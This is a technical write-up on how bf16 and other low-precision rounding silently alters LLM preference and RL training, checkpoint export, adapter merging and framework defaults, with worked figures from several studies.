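While adding padding-free DPO to TRL, qgallouedec compared training with and without padding (*DPO padding free*, 2024). The runs used a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and a tenth of the UltraFeedback dataset, with prompts and answers of at most 128 tokens each. The first two training curves did not match exactly, although the logits did, and qgallouedec could not explain the difference. A later comparison, in January 2025, produced curves that qgallouedec judged to match. The comparison does not include benchmark scores.

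The test was also easy to pass. Its script loaded the weights in bf16 and did not set a learning rate. At TRL's current default of 0.000001, the half-spacing rule implies that only about 2 percent of such weights can change. Two runs that barely change the model can have similar curves even if their gradients differ. A stronger test would use fp32 master weights, longer answers and several seeds.

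### A FlashAttention error that accumulates

Over training steps, much as over the tokens of an answer, random rounding errors largely cancel, while errors with the same sign accumulate. Most differences due to batch shape behave like random errors, but FlashAttention in bf16 can produce errors that accumulate.

For more than two years, people training small GPT-2 models in bf16 with FlashAttention reported runs whose loss suddenly exploded after several thousand steps. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, recorded the order of the batches in a failing run, then replayed the same data while changing one part of the computation at a time. Turning off FlashAttention's block-by-block processing did not prevent the failure. Using standard attention in only the second layer did, as did computing the attention output in fp32.

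Attention gives each earlier token a weight and adds up the tokens' value vectors according to those weights. To avoid overflow, the kernel first subtracts the highest score from all the scores and then exponentiates them, so the top token has a weight of $e^0 = 1$ before normalization. Qiu and Yao traced the failure through these steps:

1. Two or more tokens tie for the highest score, so each has a weight of exactly 1.
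2. In some features, the tokens' values are mostly negative. Adding two negative bf16 numbers of similar size can give a result with one binary digit too many for bf16. If that digit is 0, rounding causes almost no error. If it is 1, the sum is halfway between two bf16 numbers, and small contributions from other tokens tend to push it past halfway, away from zero. In one example, −4.7040 becomes −4.7188. The large errors are therefore all negative.
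3. The attention output becomes slightly too negative. In the backward pass, the kernel multiplies this output by its gradient and adds the products to get a number $\delta_t$ for each token. The gradient in the affected features also tends to be negative, so the error in $\delta_t$ is usually positive.
4. This error changes the gradient of the query weights, which help determine where each token attends. The difference between the fp32 and bf16 gradients is

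$$\alpha \sum_t \left(\delta_t^{\text{bf16}} - \delta_t^{\text{fp32}}\right) R_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $R_t$ is a matrix that depends on the token. These matrices are very similar across tokens and training steps, so the positive errors keep adding up in one direction.

5. The weights grow abnormally in that direction, the model's internal values grow with them, and the loss explodes.

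As a test, Qiu and Yao changed the number that the kernel subtracts when scores tie, so that no weight equals exactly 1. In exact arithmetic, this change doesn't affect attention, because the same number is still subtracted from every score. With the change, they trained the small GPT-2 model for 600,000 steps with each of two optimizers and a medium-sized one for 100,000 steps, and none of the runs exploded. Subtracting a small fixed amount would not have worked, because it introduces another rounding error that consistently goes in one direction.

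Qiu and Yao's evidence comes from pretraining, and they do not report the failure in preference training. They found similar ties and matrices in Llama-3.1-8B on a short sentence, but say this does not mean the model will fail in bf16. The failure is not inevitable even in GPT-2 pretraining, where earlier work they cite found that about 10 percent of runs diverged in pure bf16.

The error has less opportunity to build up in DPO. The GPT-2 runs had a peak learning rate of 0.001, about 2,000 times the 0.0000005 commonly used for DPO, and one DPO pass through 64,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes only 1,000 steps. DPO also pushes the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers in opposite directions, so part of the gradient error might cancel, though nobody has tested this.

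The reference model doesn't protect against this error, which occurs in the backward pass, because only the policy has a backward pass. The first loss would still be 0.6931. An engineer could look for the error in a DPO run by computing gradients for the same batches with the attention output in bf16 and in fp32, then checking whether the differences consistently point in the same direction.

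## Converting and exporting checkpoints

Software also rounds weights when it copies a model. In online training, the trainer sends new weights to the generator as often as once per optimizer step. Engineers who train a LoRA adapter usually add it to the base weights before release. They may also rename and reorder the weights for a different library, or round them to 8 or 4 bits to make the model cheaper to run. None of these steps is meant to change the model's behavior noticeably, but when one does, the software usually gives no error message.

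### Updates that never reach the generator

Many reinforcement learning systems keep fp32 master weights in the trainer and send the generator a bf16 copy, the served weights. All six open-source frameworks that Gao and Gao examined make this copy by rounding each weight to the nearest bf16 value. The weights of a released model usually start exactly on bf16 values, so a served weight cannot change until its master weight has moved halfway to the next bf16 value. Hugging Face had earlier described the result as a "nearly static model" on the generator's side.

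When Gao and Gao trained Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 0.000001, only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the served weights changed per step. The generator's policy corresponded to the optimizer's state 50 to 150 steps earlier. Miahi and Belilovsky had already used the same effect to cut traffic to the generator more than a hundredfold by sending only the weights that changed.

The usual check for training-inference mismatch cannot detect this lag. It compares the trainer's probability for a token with the generator's, but a trainer that computes in bf16 also rounds the master weights before its forward pass. Both probabilities therefore come from the same outdated copy. If $\theta$ stands for the master weights and $q$ for the served weights, the two relevant ratios are

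$$\underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{q}}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{q}}}_{\text{usual check}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\theta}}{\pi_{q}}}_{\text{lag}}.$$

In Gao and Gao's runs, the logarithm of the first ratio stayed near 0.01 per token. The logarithm of the second grew to between 0.10 and 0.16 on math problems and to about 0.45 on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth.

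A small test isolates the effect of rounding. After one optimizer step, a generator with fp32 weights improved from 0.17 to 0.84 on 64 knights-and-knaves problems, while one with bf16 weights stayed at 0.19 through three steps. Such a large jump from one tiny step probably reflects a simple change in behavior, such as finishing answers in the required form, rather than a new ability to reason.

### Two ways to keep small updates

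Gao and Gao's remedy, Fair Cast, replaces round-to-nearest with a rule whose errors average out. The rule can be stochastic rounding, which picks one of the two neighboring bf16 values at random, or error feedback, which saves the rounding error from each export and adds it to the weight before the next export.

Suppose a master weight starts at a bf16 value and increases by a tenth of the gap to the next bf16 value before each of four exports. The table gives all positions relative to the starting value, in units of that gap.

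| Export | Master | Round-to-nearest | Stochastic rounding: chance of 1 | Error feedback: master plus saved error | Error feedback: served value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 20% | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 30% | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 40% | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 on average | | 1 |

With round-to-nearest, the generator gets none of the movement. With error feedback, the served values add up to exactly the same total as the master's, and with stochastic rounding they do so on average. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, each export took 4 milliseconds with round-to-nearest, 22 with stochastic rounding and about 38 with error feedback. The extra time hardly matters because an optimizer step took at least 31 seconds, but error feedback also needed 6.9 gigabytes to store the errors.

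Changing the rounding rule also requires changing the trainer, which must compute its loss with the exact weights it sent to the generator and then apply the resulting gradient to the master weights. If the trainer instead rounds the master weights to the nearest value, its weights differ from the generator's at random, and those differences enter PPO's probability ratio and cause clipping. Without this second change, accuracy ended at zero in all four long runs with error feedback. With stochastic rounding, a 0.6-billion-parameter model fell from 0.61 to 0.13 on grade-school math within 19 steps and began repeating a formatting command. Making only the second change had little effect, because with round-to-nearest the trainer and generator already use the same rounded weights.

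Stochastic rounding also gives up some of the bandwidth savings. In Gao and Gao's runs, it changed 2 to 15 percent of the served weights per step. The problem is worse in 8-bit formats, where *Draw Once* found that redrawing the random choices at every export changed about a third of the weights each time, even when the masters had barely moved. The paper proposes adding a small random offset to each master weight once, at the start, and using ordinary rounding from then on. When the generator ran one export behind the trainer, this raised average puzzle accuracy by 11 to 19 points over redrawing at every export.

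### What the lag costs

Gao and Gao compared Fair Cast with round-to-nearest in 25 pairs of runs with matching seeds, using models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Fair Cast finished more than one point ahead in 18 pairs, within one point in 6 and behind in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 points. Many of the individual differences could be noise, since a single comparison on 512 problems has a standard error of about 3 points. But 18 wins to 1 loss would be very unlikely if the method had no effect.

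The average depends heavily on zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to work out who lives in which house from a list of clues. All three round-to-nearest runs peaked at about 0.57 and then collapsed, ending at 0.33 on average. Their answers grew until many reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Fair Cast made collapse less common. Three runs with it ended between 0.62 and 0.70, close to the 0.69 of a run with an fp32 generator. A fourth, which repeated one of the seeds, stayed between 0.53 and 0.63 for 130 steps and then fell to 0.34 in the last 15.

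The published results imply that the three zebra pairs account for almost two thirds of the total gain, and that the other 22 pairs gained about 2.5 points on average. The 6.1-point average also seems to leave out the fourth run. Using that run in place of the earlier one with the same seed would lower the average to about 5.

Fair Cast lost only on list functions, where it scored 0.523 and round-to-nearest scored 0.668. By step 29, the Fair Cast model had stopped showing its reasoning and wrote only a final answer. The lag had apparently kept the round-to-nearest model from taking this shortcut so early. When Gao and Gao restored a lag by exporting a running average of the master weights with Fair Cast's rounding, accuracy rose to about 0.71 in both seeds. They cannot yet predict which tasks need the lag.

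Larger models show the same slowdown. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, found that 99.42 percent of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's bf16 weights were unchanged after the first optimizer step, compared with 95.35 percent in fp16. The fp16 run still learned faster when they made the trainer and generator produce identical log-probabilities, so training-inference mismatch did not cause that gap. Part of the advantage that Qi and colleagues found for fp16 may therefore come from updates that bf16 rounds away. With stochastic rounding, bf16 learned as fast as fp16 in models with up to 30 billion parameters. On competition problems, however, plain bf16 usually caught up later in training.

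A higher learning rate can also close the gap. Nazemi and colleagues matched fp16's speed by doubling the rate in bf16, although the policy then drifted about 1.5 times as far from the reference model. With a bf16 generator, *Draw Once* reports average knights-and-knaves scores of 39.9 percent for round-to-nearest and 55.1 percent for stochastic rounding. Doubling the learning rate and removing the warmup raised the round-to-nearest score to 61.1 percent, but quadrupling the rate lowered it to 28.0 percent. Gao and Gao saw two collapses on math problems when they at least tripled the rate. A comparison at one fixed learning rate can overstate the benefit of better rounding, though better rounding may make results less sensitive to the rate.

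All of these experiments used tasks with automatically checked answers, and none used a learned reward model. Many of Gao and Gao's comparisons used only one seed.

### Saving a different model from the one tested

Evaluators usually test the served copy during training, but the program may save the fp32 master weights. Gao and Gao scored both on the same problems. In 5 of 9 round-to-nearest runs, the master scored at least 12 points lower than the served copy at some checkpoint, and in 2 runs it was still at least 12 points behind at the end. The largest gap was on the programming test HumanEval+, where the served copy scored 59.8 percent and the master 9.1 percent. With Fair Cast, the two stayed within 3 points of each other in all 12 runs.

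The master copy contains many small changes that rounding kept out of the served copy. These changes never influenced an answer during training, so the rewards don't reflect their effects. The export format determines whether the released model includes them, as the table shows for three saved master copies.

| Export format | HumanEval+, round-to-nearest | Countdown (number puzzles), round-to-nearest | HumanEval+, Fair Cast |
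|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 58.5% | 21.9% | 64.6% |
| fp16 | 16.5% | 10.2% | 62.2% |
| 8-bit, converted from bf16 | 60.4% | 20.3% | 61.0% |
| 8-bit, converted from fp16 | 28.1% | 10.2% | 61.0% |

Rounding to bf16 removes the untested changes, but fp16 is precise enough to keep many of them. Someone who chose fp16 for its extra precision would have released a much worse model.

*Draw Once* trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit generator and round-to-nearest. The served copy scored 86.8 percent and the fp32 master 83.2, but rounding the master to bf16 for export lowered its score to 20.4. The run had 60 steps, the first 20 at a reduced learning rate, so a typical weight could move by at most about 0.00005. A weight of 0.02 needs to move 0.000061 to reach a new bf16 value, so the export returned most weights of that size or larger to their starting values. The 8-bit grid had its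 rounding boundaries in other places, and some weights had crossed those. With *Draw Once*'s random offsets, the bf16 export scored 88.7.

Offline DPO has no generator to update, but saving the final model in bf16 involves the same rounding. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight that always moves in one direction changes by 0.0005, about four times the gap between bf16 values near 0.02. If its steps have random directions, it typically changes by only 0.000016, and rounding erases the change. Real weights fall between these extremes. None of these studies measured how much of the change from a DPO run remains after export.

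### Merging adapters

A LoRA adapter consists of two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is a correction to a frozen weight matrix $W$. Merging adds the correction and rounds the result to the format of the base model:

$$W' = \text{round}(W + sBA),$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured what remained after merging an adapter into a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA. The median correction was only 1.5 percent of a bf16 gap, and just 2.6 percent of the adapted weights changed. The merged change was 34 percent as large as the original correction, because each weight that did change moved by at least a whole gap. It also pointed in a rather different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.26 (identical directions would give 1). Merging the same adapter into NVIDIA's 8- and 4-bit version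 of the model removed 93 percent of the correction, and none of the 4-bit weights changed.

Sandha and colleagues avoided the problem by rounding the merged weights at every training step and computing the loss on the result. This trains the part of the correction that remains after rounding, though it does not preserve more of the correction. They compared this method with ordinary LoRA, using the same data, data order and learning rate.

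| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Base, NVIDIA's figures | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| Base, tested by Sandha and colleagues | 63.3 | – |
| Ordinary LoRA, merged | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| LoRA trained on rounded weights | 69.1 | 72.3 |

After merging, ordinary LoRA scored no better than the base model. The comparison does not include LoRA's scores before merging, so we cannot tell how many points it lost in the merge. The two training runs also handled attention precision differently.

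In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared the same adapters before and after merging. They had trained Gemma and Llama models to resist misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. Merging into bf16 changed the results of 48 of 51 checkpoints by more than the tolerance they had set in advance.

Merging does not always matter. *BYOD* (2026), which converts ordinary language models into ones that generate text by diffusion, found similar benchmark scores before and after merging an adapter with over 400 million parameters. This conversion probably requires much larger corrections, which rounding is less likely to erase. Scores varied too much between repeated tests to tell whether the merge caused any small differences.

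Keeping the adapter separate avoids rounding but makes the model slower. *EpiLoRA* (2026) measured 16 percent more latency for one adapter on an 8-billion-parameter bf16 model, and 43 percent more on a 4-bit version. Serving programs can also apply a separate adapter incorrectly. Sandha and colleagues found that one program applied an adapter at only 0.4 to 0.5 times its intended strength and skipped 80 of another adapter's 232 modules without reporting an error.

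### Exporting ternary models

A ternary model stores each weight as a code of −1, 0 or +1, multiplied by a shared scale. Developers fine-tune it through a hidden higher-precision weight, and the code changes when that weight crosses a threshold. The standard export tools round the hidden weights to bf16 before computing the codes, which can undo a change made in training. Suppose a hidden weight starts on a bf16 value, below the threshold by 0.3 of the spacing between adjacent bf16 values, and training raises it by 0.4 of that spacing. The weight is now above the threshold, but rounding returns it to its starting value and the code changes back.

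Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) found this in *Lost in the bf16 Cast* by comparing the codes used in training with the exported codes. They fine-tuned three models on grade-school math problems. Strict scoring accepts a number only after the required answer marker, while lenient scoring takes the last number in the answer.

| Model | Strict score before export | Strict score after export | Change in lenient score |
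|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-E-1B | 58.8% | 0.8% | −11.7 points |
| BitCPM-CANN-0.5B | 36.1% | 0.4% | −23.1 points |
| BitNet 2B | 58.4% | 30.9% | +7.6 points |

In Falcon-E, rounding reversed 96.3 percent of the changes from zero to a nonzero code. The share of answers in the required format fell from 97.1 to 21.7 percent, which accounts for much of the drop in the strict score. Under lenient scoring, the exported model still scored 23 points higher than before fine-tuning, so at least some of the improvement survived the export.

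The loss recurred with three new seeds for each model, but it depends strongly on the learning rate. Sahai and colleagues had deliberately chosen a low rate of 0.000003125 for Falcon-E. At twice that rate, the exported model scored 6 points higher than the original. At 0.0005, the rate Falcon-E's developers recommend, there was no detectable difference. Writing the training codes directly into the exported file kept all three models within a preset margin of 4 points.

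### Weights in the wrong place

Converting a model for another library can also misplace or omit weights. For example, libraries differ in how they implement rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers. Some pair neighboring numbers, so that four numbers form the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4). Others pair the first half with the second, as (1, 3) and (2, 4). A converter between the two has to reorder the attention weights. If it doesn't, the file still loads normally because every matrix has the right shape, but the model rotates the wrong numbers together. NVIDIA's *Add New Models*, a guide for its reinforcement learning library, warns that weights in the wrong order tend to produce very wrong text, which makes the fault easy to notice.

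Missing updates are harder to spot. If the generator fails to load some weights after each step, its probabilities move further from the trainer's as training continues. NVIDIA's *Model Quirks* documents a case with Gemma 3 in which the generator, vLLM, created a scaling value that was absent from the original model file, filled it with a placeholder and never replaced the placeholder. NVIDIA works around this by loading the full original weights at the start. It does not report how the error affected scores.

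Vocabulary changes can also cause problems. Models often reserve spare tokens that never appear in pretraining, and a new chat template may later use one as a marker. One of NVIDIA's diagnostic scripts checks for tokens whose input vectors are almost zero or contain nearly identical numbers. In an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, it found 1,039 near-zero vectors among 131,072. NVIDIA has seen such tokens cause infinite gradients in later training, and suggests initializing them as they would be at the start of pretraining. It gives no benchmark scores for this fault either.

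### Comparing log-probabilities before and after conversion

A simple test can catch most of these faults. Run the model before and after conversion on the same fixed list of tokens, and record the log-probability of each one. NVIDIA summarizes the differences as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\left|\ell_i^{\text{before}} - \ell_i^{\text{after}}\right|},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the log-probability of token $i$. A perfect match gives 1, and NVIDIA investigates anything above 1.05 when both versions use the same precision. The fixed text should include every special token in the chat template and range from about 100 to 10,000 tokens in length, since some position errors appear only in long texts. If the result is too high, vLLM's documentation suggests saving every parameter as the generator loads it and comparing it with the original file.

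A conversion can get a low result even if it erased the effect of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changed a typical log-probability by only 0.02, an export that undid the whole change would score about 1.02 and pass. The test therefore also needs a comparison with the model from before fine-tuning. For DPO, the margin $u$ on held-out preference pairs works well for this. If it averages 2.0 before export and 0.7 afterward, with the same reference log-probabilities, the export has removed about two thirds of the margin that training added.

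To detect lag in online training, the "before" values must come from the fp32 master weights with mixed precision turned off, because otherwise the trainer rounds the weights before using them. Computing in fp32 instead of bf16 also changes log-probabilities, even when the weights are the same. Running the comparison once before the first optimizer step, when the master and served weights are still identical, measures that difference. Any later increase is due to the lag.

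## The same method in different training frameworks

Researchers who use an existing training framework usually accept its defaults for most of the choices described so far. These defaults differ between frameworks, so "we used DPO" or "we used GRPO" can refer to different training setups, and sometimes to different losses.

For DPO, the main ambiguity is the loss. TRL sums log-probabilities over each answer by default, as in the original method. The default in Ai2's open-instruct script is a length-normalized version. If both answers in a pair have 300 tokens, the margin in the normalized version is

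$$u = \beta\left(\frac{h(y_w)}{300} - \frac{h(y_l)}{300}\right) = \frac{\beta}{300}\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big).$$

For this pair, a $\beta$ of 0.1 in the normalized loss has the same effect as a $\beta$ of 0.00033 in the summed loss. If a paper reports only "DPO with $\beta = 0.1$", readers can't tell which loss was used.

GRPO leaves more choices to the implementation. Two widely used versions are in TRL and verl, documented in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* and verl's *Config Explanation*. Both set the clipping constant $\epsilon$ to 0.2. But TRL makes one optimizer update per batch of sampled answers by default, so the ratio of new to old probability is always 1 and clipping does nothing. The version in Hugging Face's short-answer test was an exception because it took the old probabilities from the generator. With verl's defaults, a batch has 1,024 prompts and each update uses 256 of them.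 The policy therefore changes three times before the last update on a batch, so clipping can take effect.

The KL penalty also differs. TRL leaves it out of GRPO by default, whereas verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* tells users to turn it on and lists a default coefficient of 0.001. Neither framework's defaults match the settings for a long reasoning run. For imitating the training of DeepSeek's R1, Hugging Face recommends a KL coefficient of 0.001, 16 answers per prompt and up to 32,768 tokens per answer. TRL's defaults are a coefficient of 0, with 8 answers per prompt and up to 256 tokens per answer.

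Changing one of these settings can also change the effect of another. TRL divides the Dr. GRPO loss by the maximum answer length, so raising that limit from 256 to 32,768 tokens makes the loss and its gradient 128 times smaller. Adam cancels most of that change, but the smaller gradient will rarely reach the usual limit on its norm.

### Defaults in four frameworks

The table lists documented defaults for TRL, open-instruct, verl and OpenRLHF. The OpenRLHF entry comes from Pan (2026), who traced the code of seven reinforcement learning frameworks in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*. Cells are empty where these sources give no default.

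| Framework and method | Date | Precision | Loss averaging | KL coefficient | Maximum length in tokens | Mismatch correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, DPO | August 2026 | fp32 weights, bf16 computation | sum over each answer | $\beta = 0.1$ | 1,024 for prompt and answer together | not applicable |
| open-instruct, DPO | undated | | average over each answer | | | not applicable |
| TRL, GRPO | June 2026 | bf16 computation | average over all tokens in the batch | 0 | 256 for the answer | on when vLLM generates the answers |
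| verl, PPO and GRPO | 1 October 2026 | bf16 generator | average over all tokens (undated page) | 0, or 0.001 if the user turns on the KL loss | 512 for the prompt, 512 for the answer | two conflicting values |
| OpenRLHF, reinforcement learning | 17 September 2026 | | | | | available as an option |

Hugging Face describes TRL's default mismatch correction as truncated importance sampling, which limits the weight of a token or answer. But the default setting listed on the same page is a mask, which discards an answer if the trainer gives it more than three times the generator's probability. With an error of 0.01 per token, all in the same direction, an answer reaches that limit after 110 tokens. If the errors have random signs, their sum typically takes about 12,000 tokens to become that large. In both cases, the mask is more likely to discard long answers than short ones.

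In one part of verl's settings page, the correction is off, and in another it is applied to each token. The correction needs the generator's log-probabilities, which verl does not record by default, so a run with default settings should have no correction. verl's guidance is also to use the same number format in the generator and the trainer, but the page lists bf16 for the generator and no format for the reinforcement learning trainer.

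### How defaults change

Defaults also change over time. Pan counted 426 occasions in the frameworks' histories when developers added an option, removed one or changed its default. In August 2025, TRL began averaging GRPO's loss over tokens by default. GRPO experiments that used TRL's default loss in spring 2025 therefore trained with a different loss from those that used the default that autumn.

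GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one probability ratio per answer, reached five frameworks within a week of its publication in July 2025. But frameworks can implement a method differently under the same name. TRL and verl have separate settings for Dr. GRPO's two changes, which are to divide by a fixed length and to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The only Dr. GRPO option Pan lists for ROLL changes the length rule, and the only one for slime turns off the standard deviation, so someone who used just the listed option would get a different half of the method in each framework.

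The inventors of a method seldom write its implementations. Pan looked at recent methods that at least three frameworks now include, and found 70 cases of a framework adding one. Named programmers who were not listed as authors on the method's paper made 40 of these additions, and listed authors made 6. Most of the other 24 came from accounts that Pan could not identify.

Pan also read the public discussions of 88 accepted code changes that added recent methods. Only 26 included training results, and 41 still had an unresolved concern when the maintainers accepted the code. Developers may have tested the code without posting the results, but most of the discussions contain no evidence that the new code reproduces the results in the method's original paper.

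### Correcting the KL gradient

Developers have recently changed the gradient of the KL penalty in several frameworks. For a sampled token $a$, let

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}.$$

TRL estimates the KL divergence at each token as

$$k_3 = r - \log r - 1.$$

If the tokens come from the current policy, $r$ averages 1, so $k_3$ averages $-\log r$, which is exactly the KL divergence. The logged value is therefore correct on average. Training, however, needs the gradient of the divergence, which is

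$$\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = \mathbb{E}\big[(-\log r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

Software that simply differentiates $k_3$ for the sampled tokens gets something else:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k_3\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(1 - r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

This calculation leaves out the effect that changing the policy has on which tokens it samples. It therefore gives the gradient of a different penalty, the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy instead of from the policy to the reference model.

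The table compares the factors that multiply $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. A positive factor makes the token less likely, and a negative factor makes it more likely.

| Token's probability under the policy | Correct factor, $-\log r$ | Factor from $k_3$, $1 - r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the reference model's | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 10 times the reference model's | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| One tenth of the reference model's | −2.30 | −9.0 |

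The two factors are nearly equal while the policy is close to the reference model. For a token that training has made ten times as likely, the uncorrected penalty has 39 percent of the correct strength. For a token that training has made a tenth as likely, it has almost four times the correct strength, though the policy rarely samples such tokens.

One correction, which Pan traces to DeepSeek-V3.2, multiplies $k_3$ by the importance ratio $w = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ before differentiating. Since $\nabla_\theta w = w\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the product rule gives

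$$\nabla_\theta (w\, k_3) = w\,\big(k_3 + 1 - r\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = w\,(-\log r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

The unwanted terms cancel, leaving the correct factor. The weight $w$ also accounts for the fact that an older policy wrote the answers.

Another correction keeps the estimate for logging but takes the gradient from $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2$, which also has the correct factor. verl offers this as an option, written with a plus sign after the estimator's name, but its default is $k_3$ without the plus. verl also offers the simplest estimate, $-\log r$, as a loss. The gradient of this loss for a sampled token is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which averages to zero over tokens from the current policy. The logs would show a correct KL value, but the penalty would have no effect on average at the first update on each batch.

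These formulas treat each token separately, given the text before it. A token also affects the divergence at later positions, which a per-token penalty does not account for, with or without the correction.

Pan reports that an NVIDIA developer added a gradient correction by Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos to the company's NeMo-RL library as an optional setting in June 2025, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, a bug fix made the corrected gradient standard in every NeMo-RL run with a KL penalty. The experiments could plausibly have shown no gain if the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the corrected and uncorrected gradients are nearly the same, or if the penalty was small.

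TRL's default also seems to have changed. Hugging Face's June 2026 documentation lists the importance-weighted correction as off, but the mid-October code that Pan examined applies it whenever the KL coefficient is not zero. Someone who upgraded and reran a script with a coefficient of 0.001 would train with a different gradient. Users who kept the default coefficient of zero would see no change.

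### 48 failure reports in 7,075 threads

Public reports are a poor way to find out whether such changes affect anyone's results. Pan searched the 7,075 issues and discussions that users had opened in the seven frameworks since January 2025 and found 48 that described a training failure. In 23 of these, the user described a collapse or divergence but named no cause. In another 12, the user named training-inference mismatch as the cause.

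The true number of failure reports is probably higher, because Pan used keywords to select 648 threads and read only their titles and opening posts. A random sample of 250 of the remaining threads contained no failure reports, which is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 1.2 percent among those threads, or 77 more reports. Even then, fewer than 2 percent of all threads would describe a training failure.

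Failures may be common even though few were reported. Users are likely to notice a reward that drops to zero or a loss that becomes NaN, but they have no reason to report a run that ends three points below its potential unless they have a better run to compare it with. Several of the faults described earlier were of this kind. Pan also classified bug reports separately, so a thread about a wrong formula in the code would not count among the 48 unless its author had seen a run fail. We therefore cannot use the figure to estimate how many published results contain an unnoticed fault.

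### One algorithm in two frameworks

A better way to detect such faults is to run the same algorithm in two frameworks and compare the trained models. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) built a toolkit for this called AlignTune, which can run the same configuration in either TRL or Unsloth. They compared the two frameworks once with DPO and once with GRPO.

| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model | phi-2, stored in 4 bits | Llama 3.2 3B, trained in bf16 mixed precision |
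| Training data | half of a dataset of preference pairs | 1,000 grade-school math problems |
| Maximum steps | 500 | 200 |
| Trained weights | LoRA adapter | LoRA adapter |
| $\beta$ or KL coefficient | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Measures of quality | reward margin, preference accuracy, win rate | accuracy on math problems |

Lyngkhoi and colleagues report similar final quality with both backends and conclude that researchers can attribute performance differences to algorithms rather than implementations. That conclusion is too broad. The results appear in charts without repeated seeds, so the margin of error is unknown. Pan notes that Unsloth's reinforcement learning trainers are also built on TRL, so the GRPO test compares different kernels and memory-saving methods more than independent implementations of the algorithm. The shared configuration removed differences in defaults, which is right for testing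 the backends but provides little evidence about two papers that each used a framework's own defaults.

In their work on AlignTune, Lyngkhoi and colleagues also identified a way for one framework to affect another. Importing Unsloth replaces parts of Hugging Face's Transformers library for the whole program, so a script that trains with TRL may run Unsloth's code, depending on the order of its import statements. AlignTune blocks this during TRL runs. The researchers say that TRL then performed the same as in an installation without Unsloth, but they give no figures for this test.

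In the fp16 study by Qi and colleagues, GRPO in bf16 reached a peak training accuracy 11 points higher in Oat than in verl. Adding a per-token correction raised the peak by only 9 points in verl and 4 in Oat, so changing the framework affected peak accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. These runs later collapsed, so the final models might differ by more or less. Other settings may also have differed between the two frameworks.

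Results can vary even when a run is repeated in the same framework. Ai2 reran its DPO recipes for one Tulu 3 model and two OLMo 2 models and got results roughly on par with the originals, with slight differences that it attributes partly to random seeds. The Tulu model scored lower on the DROP benchmark, but Ai2 warns that DROP scores can depend on how the evaluation code parses the answers. A difference between frameworks has to be larger than this variation before the framework is a likely cause.

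### The original DPO code against TRL

*TRL/Original DPO*, a 2023 report on the experiment-tracking site Weights & Biases, compares TRL's version of DPO with the code released with the DPO paper. The original code performed better, by a margin that the report calls "quite large" without giving a number. But the original code ran in fp32, while TRL ran in bf16 and trained a LoRA adapter. The codebase, the precision and the set of trained weights all differed, so any of them could have caused the gap.

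The reference model may have differed too. The report describes the original setup as using "2 models", presumably a policy and a separate reference model. With LoRA, software can instead compute the reference log-probabilities with the adapter switched off. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same result if the base model is the intended reference.

The learning rate is another possible cause, but the report does not give the rates used. Hugging Face recommends about 0.00001 for DPO with adapters, ten times TRL's default for training all the weights. If both setups used the same rate, it probably suited one of them better.

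Two more configurations would have begun to separate the causes:

| Configuration | Codebase | Precision | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (in the report) | original | fp32 | all |
| B (missing) | TRL | fp32 | all |
| C (missing) | TRL | bf16 | all |
| D (in the report) | TRL | bf16 | LoRA adapter |

Comparing A with B would measure the effect of the codebase, comparing B with C the effect of precision, and comparing C with D the effect of the adapter. Each configuration would need a suitable learning rate, and the description of C would have to state whether bf16 applied to the stored weights or only to the computation.

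This sequence still assumes that each change has the same effect whatever the other settings are. That is doubtful, since bf16 storage can stop full fine-tuning almost completely but does much less harm to an adapter kept in fp32. Testing all eight combinations of codebase, precision and trained weights would show whether the effects depend on each other. With four seeds each, this would take 32 runs, fewer than the 38 in the report's run set. The average effect of each choice would come from comparing 16 runs with the other 16. Its standard error would be about 0.35 times the standard deviation between seeds, compared with 1.4 times when comparing two single runs.

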